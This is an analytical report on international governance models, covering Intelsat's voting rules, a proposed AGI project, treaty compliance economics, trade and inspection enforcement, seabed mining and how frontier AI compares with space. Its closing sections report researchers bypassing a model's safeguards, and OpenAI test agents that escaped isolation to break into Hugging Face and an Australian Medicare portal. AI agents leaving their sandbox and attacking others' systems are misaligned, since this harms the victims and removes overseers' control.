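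The Soviet Union ignored several American invitations to talk before accepting one in February 1964. Chayes recommended delaying the talks until June, when negotiations with the Europeans would be far enough along that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal". At the talks in Geneva, Soviet officials called the plan discriminatory because it based American control on telephone traffic and let the founders set terms for latecomers. According to the US State Department's record, the Americans answered that the country that pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years. The Soviet Union stayed out, but the United States had not tried very hard to bring it in.

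### What members paid and received

Governments signed one agreement in August 1964, and the telecommunications bodies they chose, such as COMSAT and the West German post office, signed another. Eleven countries joined at the start, although the annex listed 19 founders. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains both texts.

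Each member's quota set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Negotiators based the quotas on estimated international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American share because of places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The founders expected to spend $200 million, so West Germany, with a quota of 6.1 per cent, would pay $12.2 million.

In return, members received satellite service and a share of the revenue. They could use inventions from jointly funded contracts without paying royalties, but this right did not extend to rockets. When bids were comparable in price and quality, COMSAT had to try to spread contracts among member countries roughly in line with their quotas.

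COMSAT managed the system under a committee of members. A member needed a quota of at least 1.5 per cent for a seat, but smaller members could pool their quotas to get one. A member three months late with a payment lost its rights, and the committee could eventually treat it as having left. Ground stations needed the committee's approval to use the satellites.

### Who could block a decision

The agreement limited the combined original quotas of new members to 17 per cent, and founders' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room for them. The votes would therefore have changed as follows:

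| Members | Votes at the start (%) | Votes if newcomers held 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| 15 European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | 0 | 17.0 |

The United States would thus have kept a majority even if its share had fallen to the minimum. Hadshar and MacAskill give its starting share as 60.1 per cent and its minimum as 50.5. The annex gives a starting share of 61.0 per cent, so they seem to have transposed two digits. A starting share of 60.1 per cent would have fallen to 49.9, just short of a majority.

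The committee had to seek unanimity, but if that failed it could settle ordinary questions by a majority of the votes cast. The United States could win such a vote alone, but a quorum required the presence of other members with at least 8.5 votes.

On 14 important matters, the United States needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 votes. These matters included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges to users and COMSAT's pay as manager. The other members could not decide these matters without the United States because together they had only 39 votes.

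The European founders could block these decisions if they stayed united, because Canada, Australia and Japan could supply only 8.5 of the 12.5 votes needed. Britain, France and West Germany could not block them alone, because their combined 20.6 votes left 18.4 among the other members. They needed allies with about six more votes, for example Italy, Switzerland, Belgium and Spain.

If the committee remained deadlocked for 60 days, the requirement fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5 for four of the 14 matters: the type of satellite, budget categories, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so with their support the United States could overrule a united Europe. If one of the three sided with Europe, the deadlock continued. The lower requirement applied only to the early satellites and the first global system, which the founders hoped to complete in 1967.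 Later improvements still needed 12.5 votes.

New members would gradually have weakened the European veto. Once newcomers from outside Europe held a combined share of about 4.4 per cent, the United States could have obtained 12.5 votes without European help, if all those newcomers had seats and sided with it. The Europeans therefore had more to gain from renegotiation than the opening quotas suggest.

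In practice the committee took most decisions unanimously. The voting rules still mattered, because every member knew what would happen if the talks failed.

### The promised renegotiation

The 1964 agreement was explicitly temporary. It required the committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months. The founders hoped to bring the new arrangements into force by 1970, and all parties would have a chance to help set general policy under them.

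The conference opened on time in February 1969, but the new agreements did not take effect until February 1973. The delay suited the United States because the old rules stayed in force until then. Abbott Washburn, one of the American negotiators, told the COMSAT History Project that Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States". By the time of the negotiations it had some 69 members, and many wanted to change that. Japan and Australia, whose votes had once helped the United States offset the European bloc, proposed the compromise that led to a deal.

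The new agreements capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979. Each country had one vote in a new Assembly, but members' shares still determined their representation on the board that handled daily management. The agreements also set a procedure for members that wanted to establish separate satellite systems.

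The United States kept its promise to renegotiate, although it lost its majority as a result. It already had what it most wanted from the early years, a geostationary system that reached every continent by 1969. It also still needed other countries as customers and for their ground stations, so refusing to renegotiate would have put a successful business at risk.

The Soviet Union sent an observer to the 1969 conference, and Intelsat's *List of Documents* (1969) includes the observer's statement. But in 1971 the Soviet Union founded its own organisation, Intersputnik. Most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic, so the country had less need for an international network, and Intersputnik remained small. By 1978 Intelsat had more than 100 members, according to COMSAT (1978).

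Intelsat lost its near-monopoly to regional satellites in the 1980s and to fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination meant that poorer countries paid less too. Rich countries lost interest in supporting the arrangement, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to use satellite links to win over developing countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

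### The proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Hadshar and MacAskill require it to match the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. They offer Intelsat as a complement to two more familiar models for building AGI, the military Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN. They consider Intelsat relevant because AGI, like satellite communications, would be mainly commercial but strategically important, though they do not claim it is clearly better than either of the other models.

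Hadshar and MacAskill also infer from Intelsat that a dominant country may share some control if it keeps most of the votes, negotiates with a small group and leaves the hardest questions for later. The American government got the first agreement signed only two years after the 1962 act. They claim that Intelsat offers a relatively feasible way to design an international AGI project, but not that such a project would be desirable.

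MacAskill turned the idea into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work. Members would need its permission to train a model using more than 10^27 FLOP outside the project.

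Countries that stayed out could buy access to some of the project's models and receive a share of the profits if they accepted the same limit on training. The project's members would exclude other countries from AI-related trade. Leaders of all the founding countries would have switches that could shut down the data centres, to stop the United States from seizing the results. The project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, if technically feasible.

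The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, and other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their ownership. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

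The protection for allies depends on the rule for major decisions, such as when to deploy a model. In the main proposal, these decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade five other founders, and any four founders could block a decision. The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes.

That omission could remove the allies' veto. If unsold shares and shares held by companies do not count towards the total, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 per cent, until someone bought the remaining 23 per cent. It could then make even major decisions alone. The plan therefore depends on separate approval by the founders, whereas Intelsat required outside support on top of the American vote.

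Forethought presents the plan as tentative and probably wrong in its details, and says in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that it does not currently intend to pursue this line of research.

### How well the comparison holds

Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology, but much weaker evidence that such an organisation could stop anyone from developing a dangerous one. Countries joined Intelsat to obtain a service, and a country that stayed out mostly harmed itself. An AGI project would have to persuade governments not to train powerful models of their own, even though they might want to.

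Intelsat's founders wanted a single global system, but the 1964 agreement did not forbid members from building others. The United States relied instead on its control of rockets. Under the White House's *NSAM 338* (1965), a directive on foreign satellite programmes, it could decline to share space technology. That leverage faded after Europe developed its own Ariane rocket in 1979. The proposed AGI project would have similar leverage through advanced chips, because its founders include countries essential to making them. However, the United States depends on these allies in a way it did not in 1964, so they could hold out for better terms.

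The Soviet Union's absence did Intelsat little harm, because Intersputnik merely served other customers. A rival AGI project, however, could cause the harm that the international project was meant to prevent. Forethought would invite China to join, but not as a founder. If China stayed out but accepted the training limit, and every country qualified for the reserved shares, China would own a little under 1 per cent of the project. It could buy more by joining, but the United States would still have a majority. Soviet officials objected to similar terms in 1964, and China would have to give up far more than the Soviet Union would have, because it already has advanced AI companies.

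Military use would also be harder to separate from civilian use with AI than it was with satellites. In 1964 the Pentagon wanted to reserve half of the planned satellite system for the American government. Sweden and Austria reportedly refused to take part on those terms, and armed forces eventually built separate networks. A general-purpose AI model that can find flaws in civilian software can also help attack an enemy's software. Hadshar and MacAskill accept that this makes an agreement more difficult and suggest limiting full access to a few trusted countries. That would leave the countries most likely to race without full access.

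The promise to renegotiate may be the hardest part of Intelsat to copy. Everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms for a few years. The draft AGI treaty would let permanent arrangements wait until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. But if AGI speeds up further research, the country that controls it could extend its lead in the meantime. Its allies would then have less bargaining power in the second negotiation than in the first.

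## When do states keep an agreement that nobody can force on them?

The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat partly because it still needed the other members as customers. An agreement is self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it, given how the others would respond to a violation. A government tempted to cheat has to weigh what it would gain against what it would lose once the others noticed, and consider how soon they would notice. A simple model quantifies this choice.

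### How long can cheating go unnoticed?

In the fishing example, each country did better by overfishing, but that assumes the two choose only once. If they share the stock year after year, a country that overfishes now may lead the other to overfish later.

Suppose each country earns R a year while both comply. A country that cheats while the other still complies earns T a year, which is more than R. Once the other country finds out, it stops complying too, and both then earn P a year, which is less than R. Governments usually care less about later years, so the model multiplies each year's payoff by a discount factor d for each year of delay. With d = 0.9, a payoff next year counts for 90 per cent of the same payoff now, and a payoff in two years counts for 81 per cent. The detection lag, k, is the number of years the cheat earns T before the other country finds out.

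A country that always complies earns R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A country that cheats earns T for k years and P afterwards, which adds up to:

[T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k] / (1 − d)

Compliance pays if the total from complying is at least as large as the total from cheating. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − d^k(T − P), which rearranges to:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The left-hand side shrinks as the lag grows, so for any temptation there is a longest lag that the agreement can survive. The table gives examples with R = 3.

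| Payoff from cheating (T) | Payoff after discovery (P) | Discount factor (d) | (T − R)/(T − P) | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 6 years |
| 5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 13 years |
| 20 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 1 year |
| 20 | −3 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 2 years |

In the top row, 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53, just above the threshold, and 0.9 to the seventh is 0.48, just below it. If the government is more patient, the agreement can survive more than twice the lag in detection. If cheating earns 20 instead of 5, the others have to discover it within a year for the agreement to hold.

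In the bottom row, a country that cheats loses both the other country's cooperation and access to a benefit worth 4 a year. That benefit is more than the country ever earned by complying, yet adding this penalty lets the agreement survive only one extra year of detection lag. For the agreement to survive a six-year lag with the same temptation, the lost benefit would have to be worth about 13 a year. When the temptation is large, faster detection can therefore do as much as a large increase in punishment.

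The formula assumes that the other states will certainly discover the violation. If the cheat has a fair chance of never being caught, a smaller temptation is enough to break the agreement. The formula also assumes that the victims carry out their threat to end cooperation, even though doing so cuts their own payoff from 3 to 1. They might do better to forgive the cheat and start again, and a government that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply.

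The condition cannot be met if one violation brings a lead that nobody can reverse. Suppose cheating earns 5 a year before discovery and 4 a year afterward. The threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 4) = 2, but d^k can never exceed 1, so no detection is fast enough. Overfished stocks can often recover, but a country that has built a nuclear weapon can keep it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006, and years of sanctions have not made it disarm. In such cases other states have to stop the violation before it succeeds.

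### Do states break agreements on purpose?

In the model, every breach is a calculated choice. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, think that few breaches are. Abram Chayes had been the State Department's legal adviser during the Intelsat talks, and the argument draws on how governments work. Officials follow a treaty by default rather than continually recalculating its costs and benefits, and an official who wants to break it openly has to persuade everyone else. Governments also help write the treaties they sign, so the terms usually suit them reasonably well.

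Chayes and Chayes blame most apparent treaty breaches on vague wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that large social and economic changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help, so threatening them with sanctions would have achieved little.

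Chayes and Chayes cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as an example of vague wording, but it also supports the opposite view. The treaty required certain radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some about 400 kilometres inside its border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, which even Chayes and Chayes treat as a clear violation. Some observers thought American silence had encouraged it.

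Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply but dispute what this proves. They argue that states may comply without enforcement because they sign treaties that require little of them, just as a school orchestra that rarely rehearses can play with few mistakes if it chooses easy music. Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it.

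Their model of a tariff agreement shows why deeper agreements are harder to keep. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and can agree to cut them. Deeper cuts benefit both, but the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit. With a discount factor of 0.95, a 5 per cent cut needs the threat of a trade war lasting two periods. Even the threat of an endless trade war can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent.

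Arms control offers some evidence that states are more likely to keep agreements that require little of them. The American and Soviet agreement of 1972 on offensive missiles mostly froze launchers at existing levels, and the unratified SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much more, and several countries broke it. Two American aircraft carriers came to about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent heavier than announced. Neither government could plausibly have blamed its violation on a lack of capacity to comply.

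However, the treaties that cut nuclear and conventional forces around the end of the Cold War were deep and had little formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so it is hard to say what its government would have done without the treaties. They also concede that new technology, prices and ideas have encouraged more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

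Downs and colleagues have the better argument about compliance rates. The record on space debris fits their account, since compliance was best where it took little effort. Chayes and Chayes are more useful on what to do about a government that wants to comply but cannot. The two sides also disagree less about punishment than they appear to. Chayes and Chayes expected an open breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to provoke hostility "across the board" and damage relations for years, which a calculating government would count as a penalty.

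### Why large treaties tend to ask for little

A treaty can also fail because countries never join. The economist Scott Barrett modelled this problem for environmental treaties, and a paper from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) includes a simple version with ten identical countries. Each country benefits from every country's pollution cuts but pays only for its own. Its net benefit is 10Q − 0.125q², where Q is the total cut and q is its own.

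A country acting alone cuts 40 units, because the next unit would cost it more than the 10 it would gain. If all ten countries acted together, each would cut 400 units, because they would count the benefit to everyone. The table shows what happens when some countries join a treaty and choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group.

| Members | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Total for all ten |
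|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

If the treaty has two members, a third country earns 4,600 whether it joins or not. A fourth would earn 5,600 by joining, but 6,200 by staying out and benefiting from the other three countries' cuts. The treaty therefore stops at three members and achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain. When a member leaves, the others cut less, which punishes the leaver, but too mildly to hold a larger group together.

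Barrett's results depend on the problem countries are trying to solve. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he found that self-enforcing treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. In this type of model, large treaties form mainly when cooperation adds little to what countries would have done anyway. He used a different model in *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998) and reached a less gloomy result. In that model, 200 countries can sustain full cooperation on some problems, but even three cannot on others.

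Trade measures can encourage countries to join an agreement by penalizing those that stay out. In the ten-country example, a penalty of just over 600 would bring in the fourth country. The tenth country earns 32,600 outside the agreement and 20,000 inside, so its penalty would have to exceed 12,600. But losing trade with nine countries also hurts far more than losing trade with three. If the penalty grows faster than the gain from staying out, countries want to join once enough others have done so. The cooperation problem then becomes a coordination problem. Barrett (2016) calls the international system "very bad at enforcement" but "very good at coordination".

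Even when an agreement links trade to a shared benefit, a country may hesitate to join while membership is small. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that this link produces "at best" a coordination game. An embargo also hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders may not believe the threat. Eichner and Pethig (2015) simulated embargoes against countries that stayed out of a climate agreement and found that they could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases the threat became credible only when members compensated one another for the embargo's cost.

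### The Montreal Protocol's trade rules

The Montreal Protocol penalised countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. Its members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), from non-members, and later had to stop exporting the chemicals to them. The restrictions also covered products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits anyway.

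The restrictions also protected members that complied. Without them, a chemical company could have moved its factory to a non-member and sold the same product back to its old customers. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists this protection among the reasons for the treaty's success, alongside available substitutes and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries.

Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol as they learned more. The original text required members to halve their CFC consumption by about 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase it out altogether. They also promised to help developing countries pay for the change. Every UN member eventually ratified the protocol, and the worldwide phase-out of CFCs was due by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

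It is harder to say how much the trade rules contributed. Downs and colleagues noted that most of the early reductions came before the treaty was ratified, and cited studies that found it added little to what countries would have done anyway. Barrett wrote one of those studies, but his later *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) credits the protocol's success partly to credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement. Both views can be right, since the early critics were judging the first cuts, and the complete phase-out demanded much more, especially of countries whose CFC industries were still growing.

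In the 1990s, Russia was in economic crisis and could not meet its Montreal Protocol deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals, and foreign donors helped pay to close its factories. Russia ended CFC production in 2000. Either the pressure or the money might have failed on its own.

The trade rules could not stop secret production inside a member country. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon after the discovery, as China stepped up its inspections. Air samples exposed the cheating without any inspector entering a factory, but only about six years after emissions began to rise.

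### Inspecting ships in port

The country that registered a ship may have little interest in inspecting it. When the ship enters a foreign port, the port state's inspectors can check its safety and pollution certificates without the registering country's permission. They can also stop the ship from leaving until the owner fixes any serious defects.

Oil pollution shows how much it can matter whether violations can be detected. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but typical discharges were three to 30 times the limit. It was hard to catch a tanker cleaning its tanks in mid-ocean. In 1978 governments agreed to require certain tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, to keep it from mixing with oil. An inspector can see whether a ship has these tanks, and the owner cannot remove them between inspections.

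Downs and colleagues, drawing on work by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, report that compliance with the equipment rules was almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. A ship without the right certificate risked detention, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. In the model's terms, the new rule both shortened the detection lag and raised the cost of discovery, so it is hard to say which change mattered more.

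Port states also enforce the rules on ships that owners register elsewhere to avoid them. The pollution convention requires its parties to treat ships from non-member countries no better than their own. In 1982 European maritime authorities began coordinating their inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, and other regions later set up similar arrangements. Participating authorities share records, inspect ships with poor histories more often and can ban repeat offenders from their ports.

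Inspectors have much less influence over conduct that leaves no trace in the hull. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to pay a $40 million penalty after a newly hired engineer reported that one of its crews had used a hidden pipe to dump oily waste at sea. Owners can also avoid strict ports. The "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers, which carries Russian and Iranian oil under doubtful registrations, relies on buyers and ports that make fewer checks.

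### Aviation audits and access to markets

Airlines need permission to land abroad, so governments can make safety a condition of entry. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries have to recognise one another's licences and airworthiness certificates only if these meet those standards. ICAO began regular audits of national regulators in 1999 and publishes the results, but it cannot ground an airline.

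The United States and the European Union penalize poor compliance with international aviation safety standards by restricting access to their large markets. In 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration began assessing whether foreign regulators met the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). If a country fails, its airlines cannot start new services to the United States, and US airlines cannot sell seats on that country's airlines under US flight numbers. The European Union goes further and bans or restricts the airlines on a published list, which sometimes includes every airline from a country.

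Mexico lost its top air safety rating from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in May 2021. Its airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones, while American competitors could expand. Mexico changed its aviation law and strengthened its regulator, with technical help from the FAA, and recovered the rating in September 2023. The penalty gave Mexico a reason to act, and the assistance addressed the lack of capacity that Chayes and Chayes emphasised.

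Thailand took much longer, losing its American rating in December 2015 and recovering it only in 2025. Thai Airways had already stopped flying to the United States, so the penalty did the country little harm at first. ICAO had also issued a public safety warning about Thailand in 2015, which led Japan and South Korea to block new Thai flights. Thailand cleared that warning in about two years. The two assessments differed, but the threat to its busy Asian routes probably helped it clear the warning sooner.

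These restrictions have little effect on an airline that flies only at home or between countries with lax rules. They also give most power to governments with large markets, although smaller countries can sometimes use them too. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, China, the EU and many others barred the model from their airspace before the American regulator grounded it, even though it still had an American safety certificate.

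### Can a powerful country stay outside?

Conditional access is harder to use against a country that rejects the rules and has a large market of its own. The United States is such a country on deep-seabed mining, which UNCLOS places under the International Seabed Authority. Almost all large economies have joined UNCLOS, unlike the Moon Agreement, so the US absence from UNCLOS is a better test of what an established system can do about a holdout.

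The United States relies on its own Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issue exploration licences and commercial mining permits. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) explains that the American government regards such mining as a freedom of the high seas. UNCLOS parties disagree, since Article 137 forbids them to recognise mineral rights acquired outside the Authority's system. Under the consent rule, however, the treaty does not bind the United States.

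The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, first worked within the Authority's system through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. But the Authority had not finished its rules for commercial mining, and in early 2025 the company turned to the United States. That April President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up its reviews. In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The Metals Company's American subsidiary then applied to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed, up from roughly 25,000 in its first application, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*.

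NOAA had not issued a permit for commercial mining by November 2026. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), which supports the project, reports that the agency had postponed its next decision from the end of October to mid-December. That decision is only about whether to certify the application. Certification would open an environmental review and another round of public comments. Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* reports that a senior NOAA official promised to issue the first mining permit within 12 months. The company had earlier expected a final decision by the end of March 2027.

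NOAA had already certified a separate exploration application from the company in May. It has also moved ahead with one from another firm, Deep Sea Minerals (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). The American route is therefore becoming a real alternative to the Authority, though nobody has used it to mine commercially.

The Authority has little to withhold. Until it finishes its mining rules, a company that stays in its system can explore but cannot sell any metal. UNCLOS also has no explicit import ban like the one in the Montreal Protocol. Its members could still agree to refuse metal mined outside the system, which could hurt The Metals Company because it is considering using existing processing plants overseas. But the company may also build new plants in the United States, which wants the metals partly for strategic reasons.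 China refined 78 per cent of the world's cobalt in 2024, so an American government might support domestic processing even at a loss.

American law has so far given opponents a more direct way to resist. In September 2026 conservation groups sued NOAA over the exploration certification, arguing that the agency had withheld documents the public was entitled to see (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). Separate rulings on mining leases near American Pacific territories, which lie outside the Authority's control, suggest that even a court victory may not stop a determined government. A court found that the plans for American Samoa broke the law, but the lease sale went ahead three days later, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Court rules against deep-sea mining lease near Mariana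 Islands* (2026).

If a company brings up a commercial cargo under an American permit, other governments will face the harder choice of whether to let their ports, processing plants and manufacturers handle it. Refusing would do some harm to their own industries and their relations with Washington. If they accept the metal, other companies will have less reason to wait for the Authority.

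## How far is frontier AI like activity in space?

To train a frontier model, a developer needs a building, a large electricity supply and thousands of specialised chips, and so far all of these are on some country's territory. The government there can inspect the building, cut off the power or arrest the managers. It has no comparable physical control over a satellite in orbit. If the developer's home state is a different country, it can also give orders to the company's managers. Territorial enforcement therefore exists for frontier AI, but it gives no power to other countries, including those whose hospitals or banks a model might harm.

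Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, has compared AI to space in the mid-twentieth century, calling it "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms". *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) calls this an exaggeration in a review of her book. The criticism is right at least about the law. Laws on property, fraud and computer crime applied to data centres long before anyone trained a frontier model, whereas lawyers in 1957 had no settled rules for orbit.

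### Comparing the two

Space and AI are most alike in how few countries matter. The United States and the Soviet Union could settle the main terms of the Outer Space Treaty largely between themselves, and companies in the United States and China now train most frontier models. An agreement between those two governments could therefore cover most of the field. But they would have to keep extending it, because many more companies will be able to do cheaply in a few years what only a few can do this year.

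Private ownership makes agreement harder. Governments agreed to accept responsibility for private space companies when there were hardly any, whereas AI companies are already rich and politically influential. Chesterman notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models in Stanford's AI index. But AI companies want foreign customers, which gives foreign governments some influence they would not have over a state rocket programme.

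Outsiders can track a satellite in orbit, whereas AI training takes place indoors. Satellite images can show a data centre and its cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or selecting advertisements.

Military and civilian uses are also harder to separate in AI than in space. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit but not spy satellites, a distinction both superpowers could accept. An equivalent rule for AI would have to allow some uses and ban others of the same model.

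AI also changes too fast for the methods that produced space law. Governments opened the Outer Space Treaty for signature more than nine years after the first satellite, and a nine-year-old AI model is obsolete. Chesterman cites a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: a new technology is easiest to control early, when nobody yet knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, control has become difficult and expensive.

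Space debris threatens the operators who create it, but an AI company may never be affected by the damage its model does abroad. Most of the countries at risk also have little say in international AI governance. A UN advisory body that looked at prominent international AI initiatives found that seven countries belonged to all of them and more than a hundred to none. However, a serious AI accident could easily begin in the host state, which therefore has more reason to prevent one than to prevent a satellite from falling on a distant country.

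Perhaps the worst difference for a regulator is that a trained model, unlike a satellite, is a computer file that is easy to copy. A government that controls the original may have no control over the copies.

### What a host state can do

The United States demonstrated a host state's power in June 2026. Anthropic, an American AI developer, had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

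Three days later, the company received an order to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the commerce secretary signed the order, and that it required Anthropic to obtain an individual export licence before sharing either model with a foreign national. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

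The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models could do the same and that the work was routine for defenders. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it named the models it had tested, so others can check the claim more easily.

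To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised to expand the government's early access to important new models. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) describes some of the company's commitments, including coordination on how it releases future models, as conditions. The Commerce Department had taken a product away from what Anthropic called hundreds of millions of people with one letter, which is more power than the FCC ever had over Swarm's satellites.

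Allied governments could only ask for access to be restored. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but when the British government requested an exemption, the US government replied that there was "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). Two days after the order, the European Commission, still working out the practical effects, warned that such controls should not discriminate (*US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, Euronews, 2026). The French research minister complained of a "kill switch". When the US government began to relent on 26 June, it first approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations.

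Besides the suspension, the United States also used its influence over OpenAI. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that it asked the company to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In both cases the United States acted for its own security. If the danger had been to British hospitals, it would have had no obligation to act, and Britain could not have forced it to.

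### When the harm is abroad

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, an American company that stores AI models and data for developers worldwide.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published detailed accounts on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. A foreign government whose researchers kept their work on Hugging Face therefore relied on the victim for the first public news and waited more than six weeks for a full explanation. If governments had shared information faster, it would not have helped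 much in the first week, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved.

The United States at least had jurisdiction over both companies. Australia was in a weaker position when OpenAI agents intruded into a portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. Under the effects principle, Australian law can cover attacks from abroad on Australian computers. But investigators would need OpenAI's cooperation or American help to get its logs and reach the engineers who ran the agents. A prosecutor might also struggle to show that anyone intended the intrusion, as hacking offences usually require.

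Australia could still restrict OpenAI's business there, although it is a small market for a company of this size. Under a rule like Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, Australia would have had a claim against the American government, whether or not OpenAI had been careless.

### What a market state can do

The European Union has a much larger market to bargain with. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer normally has to appoint a representative in the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

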